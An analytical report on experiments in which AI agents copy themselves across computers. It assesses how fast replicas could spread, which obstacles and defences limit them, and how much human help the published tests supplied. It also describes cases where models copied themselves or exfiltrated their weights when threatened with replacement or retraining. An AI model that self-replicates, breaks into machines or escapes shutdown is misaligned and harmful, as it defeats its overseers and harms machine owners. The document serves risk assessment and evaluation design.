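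An agent that runs on hijacked computers pays no rent. Guan and colleagues stress that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, and criminals already break into computers to mine cryptocurrency. But the owner of a hijacked computer has a strong reason to remove the intruder, so an agent that rents its hardware may last much longer, provided it can pay.

### What holds R down outside the laboratory

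Every test so far has supplied suitable targets, and the real supply may be the main limit on growth. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B replicated in 33% of its runs against an easy target. Suppose a replica made 240 attempts over ten days and failed on every unsuitable machine. The population would then grow (R above 1) only if more than about one machine in 80 were as easy as Palisade's target. With 480 attempts, the threshold would be about one in 160.

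A random server on the internet is probably much less likely than that to qualify. But an agent doesn't have to choose at random, and it could give up on an unsuitable machine after a few minutes instead of an hour, leaving time for many more attempts. Apparently nobody has measured how often an agent that searched for its own targets would find a usable one, which is the biggest gap in any estimate of R.

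Smaller models would increase the supply of usable machines, as would the arrangement in the Toronto test, where weak devices relied on a few strong ones. But in that arrangement, each device works more slowly as more of them depend on the same captured GPU, and a defender who finds the few GPU machines can disable many copies at once.

Defenses would also lower the success rate. Palisade's researchers told The Decoder that hardened machines would stop most attempts immediately. Dividing a company's network into separate zones would let a replica reach only a few of the other machines. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents show that current models can enter some machines that nobody prepared for them, but not how often they could install a working replica there or keep it running. In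 May 2026, O'Reilly, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, knew of no case in which anyone had spread a locally run language model this way outside a laboratory.

Detection is harder to model because defenders share what they learn, while the simple models treat each removal as a separate event. Once one company has identified a replica, it can publish the signs for others to look for. The agent in the Toronto test behaved consistently enough to leave recognizable patterns. With this sharing, removal would become faster as the population grew, and R might fall from above 1 in the first week to below 1 in the third. Agents that change their methods from one machine to the next would weaken this effect, but they would still need suitable GPUs and have to move large files.

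Removing a replica also does little good if another can reinfect the machine, as the replicas in the Toronto test could. To end an outbreak permanently, owners also have to fix the flaw that let the replica in, and many are slow to do so. The WannaCry worm of 2017 spread through a flaw for which a fix had been available for months. An agent that can also exploit newly published flaws, as the one in Toronto did, would gain new targets while owners were still fixing old flaws.

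## What people supplied, and what an assisted success shows

Every agent that replicated in these tests had help from people. Researchers told the agents to spread, wrote or chose the software they ran on, and prepared the machines they spread to. Gregory Kurtzer listed such help as a reason to reject Anthropic's results. Whether it justifies rejecting a result depends on which parts of the job people did and on what the result is meant to show.

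### Seven kinds of help

Human guidance is anything people supply that the system would otherwise have to find, decide or do itself. In tests of replication it comes in seven forms:

1. an instruction to replicate, which may also name the stages of the job
2. a division of the work into parts, sometimes with a separate agent for each
3. a harness, with whatever tools, scripts and technical knowledge people have put into it
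4. the choice of a target
5. an environment from which people have removed obstacles, such as logins or security software
6. resets between rounds, in which the testers save a finished replica and restart it for the next hop
7. intervention during a run, such as a hint or a correction

The table applies this list to four experiments. "Fudan" stands for the March 2025 study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*.

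| Help | Fudan | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Zhou and Freeman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Goal only | Goal and main stages | Part of the harness, whose last phases are replication | Goal of spreading |
| Division of the work | None | A second agent for the copying (Qwen models only) | Eight phases with a check after each | Setup, cheap hardware and spreading tested separately |
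| Harness | General-purpose, with start scripts in the agent's folder | General-purpose, with every command approved automatically | Built for the task, with tools, memory and a library of guidance | In the setup test, passes on notes from earlier agents |
| Target | Address and passkey supplied | Named in the instruction | Agent had to search | Agent had to search |
| Obstacles removed | Basic software installed, access granted | One easy weakness, no defenses, suitable GPUs | A weakness in every machine, no active defenses | No login, separate server for the directing model |
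| Resets | Only between trials | After each hop in most chain runs, none in the four-server run | None during the seven days | Testing software launched the agents |
| Intervention | None | None | None | None |

Nobody intervened during a run in any of the four, so the phrase "no human intervention" is accurate for all of them. But it conveys little, since people can do the same work in advance. If an agent keeps returning to an approach that has already failed, a researcher who tells it to stop is intervening. Programming the harness beforehand to block that habit gives the agent the same correction but doesn't count as intervention. Guan and colleagues explain that several parts of their harness deal with failures they saw during development, including this habit of returning to failed approaches.

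The experiments can't be ranked by how much help people gave the agents, because none involved the least help in every category. The agents in the Toronto test started with no knowledge of the network, its operating systems or its weaknesses, while Palisade's agents knew which machine to attack. But the Toronto agents had a harness that people had designed for spreading, while Palisade's ran on general-purpose software.

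### Starting the process or doing part of it

An agent told only to "copy yourself to another machine" still has to carry out every step, and the instruction doesn't make it any more skilled. But someone who names a suitable target has done the searching for the agent, and someone who switches off the login has removed the need to break in. A success with that sort of help doesn't show whether the agent could have managed the missing step itself.

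Some test prompts give agents a plan as well as a goal. The Fudan team gave its agents no procedure, so they had to work out what replication involved. In the Palisade test, the prompt for the Qwen models listed the steps in order: get into the target, obtain a login, and start a second agent to do the copying. The agents chose their own method at each step, and in the run across four servers the prompt contained no attack code or information about later targets. But because people supplied the outline, the result is weaker evidence of the agents' ability to plan than of their ability to carry out a plan.

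Permission is harder to classify. Many agent programs ask the user to approve each command before running it. Air and colleagues turned this off for the Qwen models, and the harness they wrote for Claude and GPT approved every command automatically. This removed a person who could have stopped the agents at any command, but it gave them no new skills. The change matters if the worry is an agent that starts copying itself while someone is supervising it, but much less for deliberate misuse, because a criminal would also turn approval off.

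### Assisted results as bounds

An agent that succeeds in 19% of runs with help could succeed more often without it, because the help may not have been useful or the testers may not have otherwise drawn out the system's best performance.

Support meant to help an agent may have no effect, or even make it do worse. Zhou and Freeman gave their small agent a much stronger model as an adviser, with no measurable effect. According to 华尔街见闻, the agent was too far off track to produce useful questions. In the Palisade test, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B failed to start the second agent in half of the runs where it had full control of the target. A single agent might have done worse by running out of context, or better by avoiding the handover. Without single-agent runs for comparison, we can't tell whether dividing the work raised or lowered the 19% result.

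The other condition fails more often. Air and colleagues did not tune their harness for the open-weight models or train any model to replicate. Someone who did both might get more than 19% from the same weights, even with less help in other respects, so the figure is an unreliable upper limit on what the model could do alone.

An assisted result is more dependable as a lower bound on what a person and a system can do together, since most of what the researchers supplied is available to anyone. A criminal can write an instruction, download an open-weight model and a public harness, and pick a target. But a criminal can't remove the defenses from other people's machines, so the lower bound applies only to machines as easy to attack as those in the test. The result doesn't show how many such machines exist or how quickly someone could find them.

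On such machines, a criminal and a system together would probably succeed more often than the published rate, because the criminal can also watch a run and correct it. Claude Opus 4.5 started a server on the target in 26 of 37 runs, but only 6 of the servers answered. If a competent person had repaired the other 20, the success rate would have been 70% instead of 16%. None of the four experiments measured this kind of cooperation.

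Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, draw a similar distinction for hacking between "uplift", where an AI system makes a human attacker more effective, and "autonomy", where it carries out the whole attack. They test uplift with separate puzzles that each need one technical skill, and autonomy with complete attacks in more realistic surroundings. An assisted test of the full chain falls between the two, so people can draw very different conclusions from it.

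To apply an assisted result to a system acting alone, one has to put back the steps that people did for it. In the Palisade test, that means roughly

P(alone) = P(assisted) × P(starts unprompted) × P(finds a target) × P(gets past real defenses),

where each factor is the chance of that step given the ones before it. Take the 33% that Qwen3.6-27B achieved, and suppose that it would start copying itself unprompted in one run out of 1,000, find a suitable machine in one out of 10 of those, and get past the defenses in one out of 10 of what remains. The three added figures are invented. With them, the model would replicate by itself in about one run out of 300,000. If a criminal gives the order and picks machines without defenses, all three factors become 1 and the rate is 33% again.

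The same experiment can therefore be good evidence of a present danger from deliberate use but very weak evidence about a system acting alone. The experts who commented on the Palisade study for Live Science were more worried about criminals using agents than about AI getting out of control. The formula leaves out that a closed model would also need to obtain its own weights, though Air and colleagues suggest that it might instead train a smaller model to imitate it or use someone else's model.

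### Is the harness help, or part of the system?

If good software lets a weak model finish the chain, it is reasonable to say either that people guided the model or that they built a system that can replicate. The two descriptions suit different questions.

The case for counting the harness as part of the system is that self-replication, as defined earlier, means copying both the weights and the harness. Any knowledge people put into the harness is therefore passed on to every later replica without further work from them. A useful test is whether the tenth replica would still have the help if people stopped intervening after the first. The Toronto harness passes, including its library of guidance. So do the start scripts in the Fudan trials, because the agent copied them too, which somewhat weakens the complaint that they made the task too easy. Help fails the test if a researcher has to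 restart each replica from a saved state or fill in the target's address at every hop.

When estimating the danger from open-weight models, it makes sense to assess the model and its harness together, because nobody attacks a network with the weights alone and it makes no difference to a defender which of the two supplied the skill. In *Import AI 467*, an issue of a newsletter about AI research, Clark describes the Toronto agent as the sum of an open-weight model and a well-designed harness. Air and colleagues cite work by the security company AISLE in which small open-weight models matched the best commercial ones on some hacking tasks once they had a properly engineered harness.

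The case for counting the harness as human guidance is strongest when the question is what a model would do on its own. A model that began to copy itself during ordinary work would have only the harness it was already using, probably a coding tool or an office assistant. It would not have eight phases leading to replication, or a library covering the weaknesses it would meet. For that scenario, the Palisade results are better evidence than the Toronto results because two of Palisade's three harnesses were ordinary coding tools, although the Toronto agent spread much further.

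It is also the right answer for comparing models. Real harnesses supply less than this, but an extreme one could contain a complete computer worm and prompt the model for one word an hour. The package would replicate, but the model would have contributed nothing. The definition requires the model's outputs to direct the copying, and in this case they would not.

One can test whether success depends more on the model or the harness by keeping the harness and changing the model. With the harness that Palisade wrote for closed models, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% over three releases of Claude Opus, so the improvement came from the model. In the Fudan harness, 11 systems replicated and 21 did not. The Toronto agent ran on an open-weight model from 2025, with no retraining. If its designers are right that the model reasons well enough and the harness only supplies missing information,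 a model that reasons much less well should fail in the same harness. If the weaker model succeeded, the agent's success would depend mostly on the harness.

The harness also makes it hard to tell when a model gained an ability. A developer tests a model with the software available at the time, and someone may write better software a year later. The March 2025 study quotes a warning by Bengio and others that systems lacking abilities in tests "may well demonstrate them in slightly different settings", and offers its own success as an example. If a new harness reveals an ability, a developer can restrict a closed model but can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. Before releasing weights, a developer should therefore count the harness as part of the system and assume a better one than it has.

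The distinction may also fade as models improve. A strong agent could write a harness for its own copies, and the Toronto agents occasionally rewrote parts of theirs. Once a model can build its own harness, a good harness is no longer evidence that people helped.

### What systems do without the instruction

In judging the danger from a system acting alone, the instruction to replicate is the most important help that people supplied. Without it, the system may not try to replicate, in which case its skill at the other steps doesn't matter. The tests that omitted this instruction differ mainly in how strong a reason the agent was given to copy itself.

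In one variant of the Fudan trials, an agent copied itself to another server after reading that a new version would replace it. Nobody had told it to replicate, but it had been instructed to keep the system running, and it had read that the old version was to be shut down because of the risk of self-replication. People had therefore supplied a motive and perhaps a hint about the means. The result shows that an agent can copy itself without being told to, but not whether the instruction to keep the system running would be enough without the hint.

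In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang and colleagues gave agents a demanding job instead of telling them to replicate. According to Air and colleagues' summary of the study, over half of the models attempted self-replication under this pressure. But the job required some copying, so the study mainly tests restraint. An agent with broad permissions and a demanding task might make far more copies than anyone wanted, even if it had no interest in its own survival. Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in none of its ten trials, a result compatible with a true rate of up to 28%.

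The highest rates of unprompted copying come from an experiment with Claude 3 Opus by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), which Air and colleagues cite. The researchers first trained the model on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The model apparently acted to protect its existing values, which is close to what people fear from a rogue system. But the researchers had to do some work to create this situation, and copying weights out is only part of the chain, because a replica also has to run somewhere.

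Britain's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though its measure of the ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This doesn't contradict the other experiments, because they gave the model a specific reason to copy itself, and a spontaneous attempt is one made without such a reason. Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may not yet have a lasting motivation to replicate. That seems a fair reading, and it also suggests that gaining the ability doesn't automatically bring the motivation.

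The institute's result is more reassuring the more runs it is based on. If an event never occurs in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. A thousand runs without an attempt would therefore still be consistent with a rate of about 0.3%, which would produce 3,000 attempts a day across a million daily runs. Some attempts may also have rare triggers. If one run in 1,000 contained something that provoked an attempt half of the time, that alone would cause about one attempt in every 2,000 runs, and an evaluation that never included the trigger would miss all of them.

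Newer tests concentrate on such triggers. The February 2026 edition of the report by Liu and colleagues, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, added a scenario in which agents work with limited resources under persistent threats of termination. The report covers 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and several open-weight models. A scenario like this can measure how often a model tries to copy itself when threatened. Estimating the rate in everyday use also requires knowing how often deployed agents meet anything they would treat as a threat, which has to come from records of real use.

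Air and colleagues point out that companies are training models to pursue long tasks with less supervision, which could give agents a reason to copy themselves without anyone supplying one. So far this is an argument about what training might produce. The institute's result is some evidence against it for models up to 2025, but it doesn't cover the much more autonomous models since then.

### How to report an assisted test

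Readers could make most of these corrections themselves if evaluators reported the help as carefully as the success rate. A report should first list what people supplied, along the lines of the seven kinds above. It should then give the success rate with and without each item, which means repeating the test with one item removed at a time.

Some evaluators already do parts of this.

| Support | With it | Without it | Source |
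|---|---|---|---|
| Testing software starts the next agent | 17% (13 of 78 runs) | 6% (3 of 48) | Air and colleagues, two Qwen models combined |
| Notes from earlier agents | 61% to 84% | 45% | Zhou and Freeman, setup test |
| Advice from a stronger model | No measurable difference | No measurable difference | Zhou and Freeman, setup test |

In the Palisade runs, removing the support seems to have cut the success rate by almost two thirds, but with so few successes the true drop could be anything from nothing to about 21 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 17% and 6% requires about 130 runs in each condition. Testing a baseline and seven variants, each with one kind of help removed, would then take about 1,040 runs, slightly fewer than the 1,153 that Air and colleagues ran.

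In Anthropic's setup test, as 华尔街见闻 describes it, a harness starts a fresh agent when one gets stuck and gives it the earlier agents' notes, over six generations. The fresh agent brings another try as well as the notes, and either could raise the success rate. An agent without notes that succeeds 45% of the time would succeed at least once in three independent tries 83% of the time, which is about the same as the best result with notes, 84%. If the 84% is a rate for single attempts, the notes explain the improvement. A control group that got fresh starts but no notes would show how much the notes helped.

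Removing supports one at a time can also mislead when two of them provide the same help. For example, an agent with a library of technical guidance and internet access could lose either one and find the facts in the other. Neither support would seem to matter, although the agent would fail if it lost both. Evaluators should therefore also test the agent with every removable support taken away. It will often fail, but the milestones it reaches would still show where it first needs help.

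Some help consists of decisions, which evaluators can count. In the 2023 tests by Kinniment and colleagues, the overseer made ten edits to one run, equal to about 6% of the agent's actions. Reporting that count is more informative than calling the run "assisted". Expert best-of-N is a more ambitious method that converts an expert's choices into bits. Its poor results are a reason to report plain counts instead.

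Minutes of human work are also worth counting, if the evaluator separates work done once from work repeated for every copy. Building the Toronto harness must have taken a lot of skilled work, but an attacker would have to do it only once, however many machines the agent reached. Work repeated for each copy limits spread. If every new copy needed ten minutes of a person's time, a thousand copies would take 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Air and colleagues pointed each machine at the next one before their four-server run. That takes very little work, but someone would have to do it again for a fifth server or give the agent a way to find one.

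Full disclosure is risky because a detailed account of what helps an agent spread can also help anyone who wants to build one. The Fudan team published its harness and criticized OpenAI and Google DeepMind for saying too little about theirs. Air and colleagues released their code, prompts and records of runs. But Guan and colleagues withheld much of their harness, including details of its tools and of how it organizes the model's reasoning, and are working with their university on a way to give vetted researchers access.

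Withholding the harness is defensible for an agent that spread as well as this one did, but outsiders then can't judge how much of the result to attribute to the model. Publishing success rates with and without each support would largely solve this. An evaluator can report the success rate before and after adding a library of guidance while keeping the library private, and readers need both rates to estimate how the model would do alone.
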